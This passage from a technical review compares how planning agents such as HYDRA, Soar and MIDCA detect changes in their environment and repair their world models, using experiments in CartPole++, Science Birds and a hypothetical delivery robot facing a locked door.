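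A good score in this table doesn't guarantee a reliable alarm, because the alarm also depends on the agent's threshold. Mohan and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2.0, but in three of the four cases that the monitor detected best, eliminating false alarms required a higher one, up to 2.97.

### Gaps between the monitors

Each monitor can detect some changes that another misses. The teleporting object barely affected the reward monitor, but the object monitor could detect its unfamiliar appearance. A change in gravity leaves every object looking the same, but birds no longer fly as the model predicts. When Mohan and colleagues increased gravity in Science Birds, the inconsistency score rose immediately.

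Neither prediction-based monitor identifies the cause of a change. The plan monitor records which variables differed from their predicted values, and the repair search can use this information. The reward monitor produces only the size of an error, but it can respond to changes in parts of the world that the PDDL+ model leaves out, if those changes affect the score.

The plan monitor can also miss a change that has little effect on the variables it tracks. In CartPole++, raising gravity from 9.81 to 20 didn't trigger any repairs, and raising it to 40 triggered a single repair attempt in 30 per cent of trials. Both changes are novelties by definition, but the agent continued to balance the pole well even when the monitor missed them.

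Mohan and colleagues tested the plan monitor only together with model repair, so they report no separate detection rate. Stern and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about detection from the simpler CartPole task, in which HYDRA recovered in fewer than 20 episodes whether or not a signal told it that a novelty had arrived. Detection was therefore not a major obstacle in that task, where the model was accurate and the changes were large enough to hurt performance.

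Across the three worlds, Mohan and colleagues report evidence that HYDRA can detect four of the six types they tested: attribute, class, interaction and constraints. They report none for the splitting blue bird or the storm. The plan monitor might detect a storm that changed how high the birds flew. But a storm that only pushed them sideways could leave their maximum height unchanged, and the score would then rise only if the agent's shots also killed the wrong number of pigs.

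## Repairing the planning model by search

When a HYDRA agent's monitors signal a novelty, the agent has the plan it carried out, the observed trajectory, and a model that predicted a different one. Its repair module searches for changes to the model that would have made the prediction match the observations. Mohan and colleagues limit these changes to numbers that the designer has listed as adjustable, such as the mass of a cart or the strength of gravity. The designer also sets a fixed increment for each number. Each change raises or lowers one number by its increment, and a repair is a sequence of these changes.

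### The search algorithm

The algorithm receives the list of possible changes, the original model, the old plan, the observed trajectory and the threshold for the inconsistency score. It then works as follows:

1. Start a list of candidate repairs that contains only the empty repair, which leaves the model alone. Set the best score so far to infinity.
2. Take the most promising candidate off the list.
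3. Extend it by one change, in every possible way.
4. Apply each extended candidate to the original model, simulate the old plan with the altered model, and score the mismatch between the simulated and observed states.
5. If an extended candidate scores at least as well as the best so far, record it as the best repair. Put all the extended candidates on the list.
6. If the best score is still at or above the threshold, go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the best repair.

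(For step 5, the published pseudocode compares the score of the candidate before its extension, which is presumably a misprint.)

The agent takes no actions in the world during this search, so trying hundreds of candidates takes computing time but no extra episodes. It simulates the old plan because that is the plan it has observations for. The search can add the same change several times. In one of Mohan and colleagues' illustrations, the best repair adds 0.2 to the same variable three times.

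Step 2 needs a way to decide which candidate is most promising. HYDRA uses a weighted sum of the mismatch and the size of the repair:

h = w₁C + w₂k

Here C is the candidate's inconsistency score and k is the number of changes in it. The search tries the candidate with the lowest h first. The second term favours simple repairs. The balance between the weights matters because the scores can be very small; in CartPole++, the threshold is only 0.009. If both weights were 1 and the scores were a few hundredths, one extra change would always outweigh any improvement in the score. The search would then try every repair with one change, then every repair with two, and so on, with almost no guidance from the observations.

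### Finding the mass of a cart

In their main CartPole++ test, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times heavier, raising its mass from 1 to 10. The agent's equations of motion remained correct, but one of the numbers in them was now wrong. The agent could adjust 14 numbers:

| Quantity | Starting value | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Cart mass | 1 | 1 |
| Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pole length | 0.5 | 0.1 |
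| Gravity | 9.81 | 1 |
| Pole angle limit | 0.165 | 0.01 |
| Push force, all directions together | 10 | 1 |
| Push force, each of four directions | 10 | 1 |
| Cart velocity, each of two directions | 1 | 1 |
| Pole velocity, each of two directions | 1 | 1 |

Each number can go up or down, so extending the empty repair gives 28 candidates. One of them raises the cart's mass to 2. If that candidate has the lowest h, the algorithm extends it in 28 ways, including raising the mass to 3. The repair that Mohan and colleagues report changes only the cart's mass, raising it by 9 to the correct value of 10.

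The remaining mismatch was 0.0068, below the 0.009 threshold at which the search stops. A person can read the result directly, since "cart mass: +9" shows what the agent now assumes about the world. A neural network would spread comparable knowledge over thousands of weights.

### How large the search becomes

Mohan and colleagues give the *branching factor*, the number of new candidates that come from each old one, as 2ⁿ for n numbers, or 16,384 for 14. But their pseudocode adds one change at a time, and each number can go up or down, so the branching factor is 2n, or 28. A factor of 2ⁿ would fit an algorithm that could change any subset of the numbers in a single step.

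The worry about the size of the search is still justified, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. There are 28⁹, or about ten trillion, sequences of nine changes, although many contain the same changes in a different order and so produce the same model. The search would need only 9 × 28 = 252 simulations to find the cart's mass if the heuristic always picked the right candidate, but it could take far too long if the heuristic often picked wrongly.

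*Focused repair* avoids most of this growth by allowing only one kind of change in each candidate. Once a candidate has raised the cart's mass, the algorithm can extend it only by raising the mass again. The candidates then form 28 separate chains, which contain 252 repairs of up to nine changes. Focused repair therefore needs no more simulations to cover that depth than the general search needs with a perfect heuristic. With good guidance, it could find the cart's mass in 36 simulations. In the experiment, general repair took 19 seconds and focused repair took 1.34 seconds on average.

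Focused repair assumes that the novelty has a single cause. Mohan and colleagues give the example of a robot that has turned slightly off course. Both its coordinates are wrong, but the cause may be one worn wheel. However, the algorithm repairs the model by changing numbers in it, and one cause can affect several of those numbers. If someone replaced the pole with a longer one of the same material, both its length and its mass would change, and focused repair could correct only one of them.

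A designer can sometimes prevent this problem by choosing which numbers repair can adjust. In CartPole++, a stronger motor increases the push in all four directions. If the model listed only a separate force for each direction, repair would need four corrections. The list also includes a force common to all directions, so focused repair can correct all four by changing that one number.

### Recovery in CartPole++

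Mohan and colleagues ran 10 trials of 30 episodes each, making the cart heavier after episode 7. They compared HYDRA with a planning agent that never repaired its model and with two versions of a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Only one version kept learning after the change.

All four agents balanced the pole perfectly or almost perfectly before the change. Afterwards, the networks fell to about 20 per cent of the maximum reward and the planning agents to about 40 per cent. HYDRA returned to about 100 per cent in as few as 6 episodes. The network that kept learning took about 300 episodes to reach 40 per cent, so that result must come from a longer run than the 30-episode trials. The two agents that couldn't adapt did not recover.

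The planning agent without repair is the more useful comparison because it shared HYDRA's planner and original model. Its failure to recover is good evidence that the repairs caused HYDRA's improvement. When Mohan and colleagues doubled or quadrupled the force of every push, reward fell by 80 to 90 per cent, and again only the agent with repair recovered. HYDRA also recovered much of its performance after they made the pole three or four times longer.

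The comparison with the networks is harder to interpret. HYDRA started with the laws of motion and had to correct one number, while the networks had to learn new behaviour without a built-in variable for the cart's mass. The result shows that a mostly correct model is valuable when little data is available, but not that searching for repairs is better than other ways to adjust such a model. For example, Mohan and colleagues did not compare HYDRA with fitting the same 14 numbers to the observations by numerical optimisation.

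They also chose changes that they expected the method to detect and handle. In CartPole++, the list of adjustable numbers included every parameter of the dynamics, so it didn't single out the cart's mass. But every change they tested there was to a number on the list, and the correct cart mass was exactly nine increments from its starting value. The method cannot make a change outside the list, such as adding a condition about a lock to the delivery robot's "open door" action.

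In one test, Mohan and colleagues raised gravity to 80, about eight times its normal value, which left the pushes too weak to keep the pole up. HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, but even the correct value for gravity would not have restored control. The repair algorithm has no step for detecting that a task has become impossible, and its loop ends only when a candidate scores below the threshold.

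### When several repairs fit

A repair can match everything the agent has observed and still be wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's model includes the spring closer, which shuts the door ten seconds after it opens, and the caretaker then shortens the delay to six seconds. The robot takes seven and a half seconds to reach the doorway and can't see the door until it arrives. It expects the door to be open but finds it shut.

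If the search adjusts the delay in one-second steps, it tries nine seconds and then eight. With either value, the model still predicts an open door, so the mismatch stays the same and doesn't show whether the search is going in the right direction. At seven seconds, the model predicts a shut door, the mismatch disappears, and the search stops. The model is still wrong by a second, but this will cause another mismatch only if the robot later arrives between six and seven seconds after opening the door.

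In experiments, when Mohan and colleagues doubled the push force from 10 to 20 newtons, HYDRA estimated the new force as 20 newtons in some cases and 21 in others. When they quadrupled the force, HYDRA sometimes made a wrong repair based on a single episode, and its performance varied widely between trials for several episodes. It converged on a correct repair as later episodes supplied more evidence. This correction depends on the monitor, because HYDRA searches again only if the wrong model produces another mismatch above the threshold.

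A repaired model can also be good enough for the task without matching what changed in the environment. In an earlier test on ordinary CartPole, Piotrowski and colleagues lengthened the pole and either strengthened gravity or made the cart lighter. Their agent recovered its best performance in about 20 episodes, but the two repairs they give as examples each change only one number. One lengthens the pole by 0.3, and the other increases gravity by 1. HYDRA searches for the smallest change that reduces the mismatch, which may not be the change that occurred.

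An agent can keep several possible repairs instead of committing to one. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tested this on 24 simulated devices. Each device had two stages, and a hidden rule determined which combinations of four switches each stage accepted. The controller began with a wrong rule and six observations of each stage. For one device, 20 rules still fitted the observations of the first stage and nine fitted those of the second.

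For each stage, a language model proposed one rule that fitted the observations. One version of the controller treated these rules as certain. Another gave each proposed rule half the weight, divided the other half equally among all the rules that fitted, and then chose the action with the lowest expected cost. This reduced total cost by 2.14 per cent, and most of the savings came from a subset of the devices.

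The gain is small, but HYDRA could adopt the idea with little extra work because its search already produces a list of scored candidates. The search returns the best candidate, and HYDRA plans as though that model were correct. A delivery robot that kept both six and seven seconds as possible delays could choose to arrive within six, if driving faster had little downside.

### Science Birds and PogoStick

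In Science Birds, Mohan and colleagues increased gravity so that birds fell short of their targets. HYDRA could adjust its model's values for gravity, the birds' launch velocity and the pigs' resistance to damage. In five trials of 30 episodes, again with the change after episode 7, its success rate dropped sharply and recovered by episode 28. The time HYDRA took to find a useful repair varied considerably between trials.

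This is much slower than in CartPole++, probably in part because the model is less accurate and the monitors wait for several bad episodes in a row. The increment for gravity is also only 0.1, so raising gravity by 1 takes ten changes.

Model repair can at best restore the agent's normal performance, which depends on the planner and the rest of the model. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) compared several versions of HYDRA's planner with other Angry Birds programs on 25 random levels of each type. All the HYDRA versions did better than the other programs on the simple levels, which require accurate shots, but worse on the complex ones.

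The PogoStick test multiplied the log yield by two, three or five. The agent could adjust its model's yields for logs, platinum, diamonds and saplings in increments of 1, so correcting the log yield took between two and eight changes. HYDRA's average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000 because the agent needed fewer actions to gather its materials. Mohan and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that couldn't repair its model. Such an agent might also have benefited from the extra logs if it noticed it already had enough and replanned.

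### Changing the order of tasks

Some novelties make HYDRA's usual order of tasks unworkable. In one altered level of Science Birds, a wooden platform holds up a stack of blocks. HYDRA normally aims first at the pig it can hit with the lowest shot, which here is the bottom one. The platform then collapses, the falling blocks shield the other pig, and HYDRA loses because it has only two birds.

HYDRA's remedy is to move the task at the top of its priority list to the bottom. With two pigs, this makes the agent shoot at the upper pig first. Over five trials, the success rate of the agent without reordering collapsed after the change, while that of the agent with reordering recovered to about 50 per cent. The agent with reordering shot in the right order but hit the upper pig only about half the time, and one miss loses the level.

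Mohan and colleagues call this strategy "blind" because it doesn't use information about why the old order failed. Repeatedly moving the top task to the bottom also reaches only a few of the possible orders. With four pigs, it would try 4 of the 24. The researchers suggest choosing among orders by their expected value, estimated from past successes and failures. Reordering does not correct the model, so the agent still cannot predict that the platform will collapse.

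### Several aircraft in a simulated battle

In the military simulator, where aircraft attack a radar station, Chao and colleagues let the agent adjust five things: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, whether a site that must not be harmed is close to a target, the range of each enemy's missiles, and how much damage each enemy can withstand. They chose these by hand because letting the agent change every variable would have made the search too large.

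The algorithm needed an addition to handle bad weather. An aircraft that fails to reach its destination may have met a storm anywhere along its route, which means that many repairs fit the observations equally well. After a battle goes wrong, the agent adds a storm to one part of its map and records the locations it has tried. If the next battle also goes wrong, it tries a different location. In one campaign, the agent needed three repairs to find a storm three grid cells from the aircraft's starting point.

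Chao and colleagues introduced one change at a random point in each campaign of 20 battles and compared HYDRA with an agent that did not detect or adapt to changes. The table gives the post-change percentages from the more realistic of their two simulators.

| Change | Target destroyed: no repair | Target destroyed: HYDRA | Aircraft survived: no repair | Aircraft survived: HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
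| Longer missile range | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| Tougher target | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 |
| Severe weather | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

Repair helped most with the weather and the tougher target. With the longer missile range, it saved many of the aircraft but rarely led to success. In the simpler simulator, the agent destroyed the target every time after the same kind of change, but only 50 per cent of the aircraft survived.

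HYDRA also did worse than the agent without repair before some of the changes. It destroyed the target in 78 per cent of battles before the missile range changed and 83 per cent before the target became tougher, while the other agent destroyed it in every battle. HYDRA's false alarm rates in those two tests were 22 and 17 per cent, the same as its failure rates. Either ordinary failures caused the false alarms or unnecessary repairs caused the failures. Chao and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to HYDRA's unfinished model of the realistic simulator. They describe the other agent as identical to HYDRA apart from detection and repair, but elsewhere as the simulator's own planner, so it is unclear how much of the difference in the results is due to repair.

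HYDRA's model is deterministic, so it also had trouble with chance outcomes. An aircraft that flew within range of the improved missiles escaped about half the time. The rest of the time, the enemy shot down one aircraft while another destroyed the target. The model predicted that every aircraft would survive, so each loss added 10 to the inconsistency score. No available change to the model could remove this mismatch.

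In other battles, the enemy sent advanced fighters or changed where its aircraft patrolled. HYDRA had no adjustable quantity for enemy aircraft, so it often explained its losses by increasing the missiles' range in its model. This made the planner choose a wider route around the missile site, which also happened to avoid the enemy aircraft. In the simpler simulator, the agent then destroyed the target every time, even though its model was wrong about what had shot its aircraft down.

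## When the model lacks the right action or rule

HYDRA's search can change the numbers in a model but cannot add anything to it, so it could not add the missing lock condition to the delivery robot's "open door" action. A robot may also face larger gaps, such as a kind of object that its model doesn't include or a skill that nobody gave it, like turning a key.

An agent that lacks the right action or rule can learn new behaviour through trial and error, relearn the rules that predict what its actions do, or guess what is missing and plan actions to check the guess. If several corrections fit the evidence, it can keep them all and account for the uncertainty when it acts.

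### Learning a skill and returning to the plan

In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) had the agent learn a way past the failed step without changing the planner's model. Their agent crafts a pogo stick in a grid world, a task much like HYDRA's PogoStick. After each action, it checks whether the effects listed in its model have occurred. If they haven't, it has reached what Goel and colleagues call an execution impasse. Unlike most impasses in Soar, this one arises after the agent has chosen and carried out an action.

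The agent then uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, to replace that one step. In each practice episode, it follows its plan up to the failed action and then explores. It earns 1,000 points for producing the effects that the rest of the plan needs, provided the planner can still reach the goal from there. If the planner can't, perhaps because the agent has wasted its materials, the agent loses 350 points. It loses 1 point for every other step. While exploring, it favours new actions and the failed action, on the assumption that they are relevant to the problem.

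In the hardest test, the agent could get rubber only from a new kind of tree, by placing a tap while standing one block away. Its model could not express "one block away", so the planner could not have found this solution. The best version of the agent learned it in about 28,500 steps and then succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. Two neural networks that had already learned the original task never adapted. In another test, the crafting table was on fire and the agent had to fetch water. The fastest version adapted in 4,400 steps, compared with 167,000 and 790,000 for the networks. But when the agent had to scrape planks from trees instead of breaking them, ordinary exploration was faster and more reliable than favouring certain actions.

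The learned skill is a neural network attached to the failed action, but the planner's definition of that action stays wrong, so the agent tries the old action each time, sees it fail, and then uses the skill. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) describes a later method that also learns new actions for the planner. This is harder because the agent has to work out which facts matter. For example, an agent that can't reach a table may not know at first that a closed door is the cause, and has to repeat the attempt before it can define the action correctly.

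*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner decide when to return control to the planner. Its "bridge policy" has an extra action, CallPlanner, which makes a new plan from the current state and runs it. One test resembles the delivery robot's problem: a robot must drive along a row of cells and switch on a light, but its model doesn't include the doors in the way. The learner earns a reward only when the light comes on, and the reward shrinks with each action it takes. Because a call to the planner counts as one action, the best policy is to open the door and call the planner immediately.

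The policy observes only the nearest object it can interact with, so a skill learned at one door works at others. It needed about 150 practice runs in two of the three simulated worlds, and the robot could then handle longer rows with several doors. In these tests, the learner without CallPlanner typically got stuck after the first obstacle. RAPid-Learn gives more frequent feedback, which may help in complex worlds, but Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly. They expect a single bridge policy to fail where there are several kinds of obstacle.

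Practice could help the delivery robot learn to turn a stiff door handle. It would help much less if the door were locked and the key were in the caretaker's office, because the robot would have to find a long sequence of useful actions by chance.

### Relearning the rules

WorldCloner, which Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, designed, corrects its predictions before it changes its behaviour. Each of its rules contains a range of states, an action and the change that follows. For example, a rule might predict that "forward" moves the agent one column to the right if it is anywhere in columns 1 to 5. After each action, the rule learner does one of four things:

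- If an existing rule predicted the change, it does nothing.
- If a rule has the right action and change but doesn't cover the state, it widens the rule's range.
- If a rule covers the state but predicted a different change, it splits the range to exclude that state and adds a rule for the exception.
- If no rule fits, it creates one from that single observation.

After its initial training, WorldCloner stops learning until observations contradict the same rule twice in a row, or its predictions from the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. Suppose the agent has learned to open a door with a yellow key, and the lock then changes so that only a blue key works. WorldCloner replaces the old rule with one that predicts no effect from using the yellow key. It then retrains the neural network that chooses its actions, using 60 per cent real experience and 40 per cent experience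 simulated with the new rules. The agent did not fully recover when the simulated share was higher.

Balloch and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that uses no model of the world, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural model. The table shows how many real steps each needed to recover in a small grid world, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
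|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 needed fewer real steps after the key changed, but it updated its policy 382 million times, compared with 1.63 million for WorldCloner. WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, so most of its 980,000 steps probably went into finding the blue key and retraining the network. A planner could have used the corrected rule immediately.

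When the lava became safe, WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react because it already had a route around the lava and rarely tested its prediction that the lava was deadly. A trigger that depends on failed predictions cannot detect a change that the agent never encounters.

Two failed pushes at the locked door would be enough to trigger WorldCloner. But like FOIL in MIDCA, it can use only the features it is given. If no feature represents the lock, the delivery robot could learn only that pushing this door does nothing, and it might keep avoiding the door after the caretaker unlocks it.

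### Guessing what is missing and checking the guess

A household robot can't practise using a microwave for thousands of steps. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest what the robot might not know. Its system, HUME, compares the goal with the planner's model to look for missing information. If the task is to serve a heated chicken burger, the robot may not know where to find a burger, whether it contains chicken or how to heat it. For each gap, the language model proposes a hypothesis, a change to the PDDL model and the conditions under which the robot can check the hypothesis.

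HUME gives the planner a "verify" action for each hypothesis, so a single plan can include both the task and the checks. The planner assumes that every check will succeed. If one fails, HUME records the result, prompts the language model for another hypothesis and plans again. Using an object with an unchecked hypothesis carries a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for other objects, which favors plans that check early. An object detector checks whether objects exist, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks their attributes and the effects of actions.

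In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. It guessed that the "increase" button added 10 seconds, pressed it, saw the display rise by 5, and corrected its model.

Xiao and colleagues tested a PDDL planner and a language-model planner, each in three versions. One version used no hypotheses, one accepted its hypotheses as facts, and one checked them. The tests covered a blocks world with appliances of unknown function, eight tasks in five simulated houses, and five tasks in a real home. The table gives success rates in per cent.

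| Setting | Planner | No hypotheses | Accepted as facts | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and appliances | PDDL | 0 | 42 | 87 |
| Blocks and appliances | Language model | 28 | 36 | 69 |
| Simulated houses | PDDL | 0 | 65 | 82 |
| Simulated houses | Language model | 31 | 49 | 57 |
| Real home | PDDL | 0 | 27 | 93 |
| Real home | Language model | 27 | 27 | 87 |

The PDDL planner could not find a plan without the hypotheses. In the real home, where each version made 15 attempts, checking raised successes from 4 to 14 with the PDDL planner and from 4 to 13 with the language model, so it mattered much more there than the choice of planner. These figures measure planning more than physical skill, because the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand if the robot dropped something.

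When the version with checks failed, it was usually because a check gave the wrong result. The robot sometimes mistook a fish burger for a chicken one, and its grip could hide the label it needed to read.

HUME would probably not help at the locked door in its current form, because the robot's model already includes everything in the goal, "parcel in the office", and contains a plan for reaching it. Xiao and colleagues leave generating hypotheses from failed actions to future work. They also assume that the robot already has the physical skills it needs.

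### Asking a language model to correct PDDL

A language model can also edit the definition of an action directly. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested this on 12 planning domains into which earlier researchers had inserted errors by adding or removing preconditions and effects. Each domain came with some test plans that should work and others that should fail at a particular step.

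Their baseline was a symbolic program that finds the smallest set of edits satisfying every test. If several sets are equally small, it picks one arbitrarily. It also ignores the names in the file, whereas a language model can use them and might infer, for example, how an action called "open-door" is related to a predicate called "locked".

The researchers compared the proposed edits with the original corrections using an F1 score, which combines the share of proposed edits that were right with the share of correct edits found. They also counted how many test plans behaved as they should after the repair.

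| Method | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were much better at recovering the intended model, but their repairs did not reliably pass the tests. In the Thoughtful domain, both language models in the table passed only 6 per cent. Giving them the test plans didn't always help, perhaps because long plans are hard to reason about together. The benchmark is public, so the language models' training data may include some of the original domains.

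Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest using a language model to rank possible edits and a symbolic program to guarantee that the chosen ones pass the tests. They have not yet built this system. Their prompts also forbade new predicates, so if a file had no predicate for "locked", a model could not have added a condition about the lock.

### Two explanations for a closed door

Suppose the delivery robot pushes the door while holding the parcel, and the door stays shut. The caretaker may have locked it, or may have fitted a new handle that the robot can turn only with an empty gripper. The robot can explain the failure with one edit to its "open door" action, by requiring either that the door is unlocked or that the gripper is empty. But the two explanations call for different responses. If the door is locked, the robot should ask the caretaker to unlock it, which takes 4 minutes. If the handle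 is new, it should put the parcel down, open the door and pick the parcel up again, which takes 2 minutes.

As in Hwang and Won's experiments on retaining repairs, suppose the robot gets one attempt and must then use a backup that always works. Here the backup is the loading ramp, which takes 10 minutes. The expected time for an attempt is

L = c + b(1 − p)

where c is the time for the attempt, b is the time for the backup and p is the probability that the attempt works. If the two explanations are equally likely, the times in minutes are:

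| Next move | Door locked | New handle | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the caretaker | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Put the parcel down and use the handle | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Take the ramp | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Look at the lock for 1 minute, then choose | 5 | 3 | 4 |

A robot that assumed that a lock was the problem would ask the caretaker and expect this to take 4 minutes. Because the cause is uncertain, asking the caretaker first actually takes 9 minutes on average, 2 more than trying the handle first. Asking first is faster on average only if the probability of a lock is above 60 per cent.

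Looking at the lock first is better still. It lowers the expected time for the rest of the delivery from 7 minutes to 3, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 4 minutes. If the robot could see the lock only from the other side of the door, it would have to take the ramp to look, which would take more time than it saved.

### What tests were worth

For the two-stage devices that Hwang and Won simulated, the expected cost of an attempt was

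L = c_A + p_A c_B + b(1 − p_A p_B)

The controller runs stage B only if stage A succeeds, and runs the backup if either fails. GPT-6 Astra proposed the repairs, one for each stage. All 48 fitted the observations, but only 16 were correct.

Giving each proposal half the weight, instead of treating it as certain, reduced the overall cost slightly, but it lowered costs on only 8 of the 24 devices and raised them on 9. Testing reduced the total cost of the controller that used half weights by 7.8 per cent when each test cost 0.25 units, compared with 8 for the backup. At 1 unit per test the saving almost disappeared, and at 4 units the controller ran no tests. When Hwang and Won also counted the cost of resetting the device and preparing it for each test, testing no longer saved anything on separate tasks.

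In one recorded task, a test changed the controller's decision. The controller estimated only a 28 per cent chance that stage B would accept a certain switch setting, so it planned to use the backup at a cost of 8 units. It then tested the setting at a cost of 1 unit, found that it worked, and completed the task for another 3.25 units. Hwang and Won chose this case as an illustration. A controller that gave equal weight to every repair that fitted would have tried the successful route without a test.

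The researchers then gave each device 64 jobs in a row and let every controller learn from the results. Some controllers could also run four tests per device before or during the work. The table shows total costs, including the cost of the tests.

| Way of choosing tests | Half the weight on the proposal | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 8,500 | 7,960 |
| Largest expected saving on the remaining jobs | 8,069 | 7,978 |
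| Most information about the rules | 8,216 | 7,921 |
| Random choice (average) | 8,347 | 8,060 |

Tests helped the controller that favoured the language model's proposals, but the controller with equal weights did better even without tests, probably because it used the backup less often. Using the backup gives no information about the rules, just as the delivery robot learns nothing about the door by taking the ramp. During ordinary work, the controller with equal weights disproved 30 of the 32 wrong proposals, while the one that favoured the proposals disproved only 16.

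However, on separate tasks without tests, weighting the proposals equally performed slightly worse than treating them as certain. An agent that will use the same door every day therefore has more reason to keep considering alternative proposals than one that will use it once.

In a smaller test with eight switches instead of four, committing to a single proposed repair cost 3,106 units, more than the 3,072 for using the backup every time. Keeping all the candidate repairs reduced the cost to 3,055, but the test had only six devices, so the difference could be due to chance.

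In all these experiments, the true rule was among the candidates because Hwang and Won limited the rules to a small formal language and considered every rule that fitted. The delivery robot would have no guarantee that its candidates included the true explanation. It could compare a lock and a new handle as explanations only if its designer or a language model had suggested both.

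## Choosing the trigger and the place of the meta-level

Agents built on Soar, MIDCA and HYDRA can all catch trouble in their own planning, but they catch different trouble at different moments. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, argue that shared labels such as "memory" and "planner" hide differences of this kind. They compare architectures by what information a mechanism uses, what triggers it, what it changes and what the agent learns. A similar comparison of the three designs looks like this:

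| | Soar | MIDCA | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent monitors | The outcome of each decision about operators | A trace of its own mental states and mental actions | Object types, predicted and observed states, and sometimes reward |
| What fires the trigger | An impasse | A failed metacognitive expectation | An unknown object, or a mismatch above a threshold |
| When the meta-level runs | While an impasse lasts | After every phase of the lower cycle | Monitors run on each episode, repair only after a signal |
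| What it may change | The choice or application of an operator | Goals, reasoning method, definitions of actions | Listed numbers in the model, order of tasks |
| What the agent keeps | The result and, with chunking on, a new rule | The trace and any change to goals, method or model | The repaired model or new task order |
| What the designer writes | Task rules, and any special rules for substates | Expectations, explanation patterns, learning steps | The model, adjustable numbers and their increments, thresholds |

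Soar's trigger needs the least preparation, but it doesn't detect wrong knowledge. HYDRA's plan monitor responds to any large prediction error, whereas MIDCA's upper cycle responds only to those the agent can't explain.

A false alarm also does more damage in HYDRA than in Soar. An unnecessary substate in Soar wastes time but usually has no lasting effect, while an unnecessary repair changes the model that HYDRA uses to make every later plan.

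### When the door needs a key

Suppose the caretaker fits a lock to the delivery robot's door and hangs the key in the mail room. The robot could grip and turn the key, but its rules, explanation patterns and planning model don't include keys. This example is hypothetical, and its outcomes follow from the published descriptions of the three designs.

A Soar robot might not notice the problem. If "open door" stays selected until the door opens, the robot reaches an impasse. But without a time limit, it can't tell a locked door from a slow one and might wait indefinitely. If instead a rule ends the operator as soon as the arm finishes pushing, the camera still shows a shut door, so the robot proposes "open door" again and selects it without an impasse. It repeats this cycle until its battery runs out.

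One extra rule could break this loop by rejecting "open door" after three pushes with no change. The robot would then take the ramp or, if it had no other operator to propose, reach an impasse and perhaps ask for help.

*A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A one-armed robot putting leftovers in a refrigerator closes the door after each item, then immediately opens it again for the next. The robot detects no problem in its own reasoning, but an instructor tells it to improve. It then recalls its actions from episodic memory, finds that it keeps returning to exactly the same situation, and learns not to close the door while items remain. The delivery robot could discover its repeated pushing in this way if somebody complained about the parcel. It would still have to know, or learn from that person,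 that the door needs a key.

A MIDCA robot could detect the failure after the first push, when its lower cycle failed to explain the shut door. But MIDCA's pattern for the garden applies only when a native plant has died, so the designer would have to supply another pattern for doors in advance. If no pattern fits, the upper cycle has no cause to negate, so it adopts no goal. The lower cycle then resumes and plans to push the door again.

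Even a suitable pattern might not be enough. Suppose it attributes the failure to the robot's knowledge of "open door", and the robot runs FOIL on its past attempts, which include many successful pushes from before the lock and one failed push from after it, all without a key. Even if the designer supplied a relation for holding the key, it is false in every example, so FOIL can't use it to separate the failure from the successes. The robot would have to try the door with the key, but the learning step Cox and colleagues describe doesn't include experiments.

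HYDRA compares the whole planned delivery with what happened. Suppose its score uses three facts, each stored as 1 or 0: whether the door is open, whether the robot is in the office, and whether the parcel is in the office. The prediction is right at the start and after "pick up". It is wrong about one fact after "open door", two after "drive through" and all three after "put down". The distances are therefore 0, 0, 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the inconsistency score is about 0.60. If ordinary deliveries score close to zero, the robot could detect the problem after one delivery, or after four under the stricter rule for Science Birds.

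The repair search can't add a key to the model, but it might still find a change that fits. Suppose the delay on the door's spring closer is one of the numbers it can adjust. If it reduces the delay from ten seconds to zero, the door in the model shuts as soon as it opens, which matches everything the robot observed. The planner would then choose the ramp, and the parcel would arrive, but the robot would never use the key. If the search can't adjust the delay either, it may find no repair, and it has no rule for giving up.

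HYDRA's monitor for unknown objects might help a little. Mohan and colleagues had the agent pick up unrecognised objects in PogoStick and shoot a bird at them in Science Birds. A delivery robot with the PogoStick rule might collect the key on the day it appeared, without knowing what it was for.

A designer could combine parts of these systems. HYDRA's comparison of predictions with observations would detect the Soar robot's endless pushing. MIDCA's search for explanations could stop a HYDRA robot from changing its model just because a colleague was leaning on the door. But the combined robot would still need a source for the idea of a key.

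### Ordinary reasoning or a separate cycle

A Soar agent thinks about its own reasoning with the same rules, memories and decision procedure that it uses for its task. MIDCA has a second cycle for this purpose. Researchers disagree about which arrangement is better.

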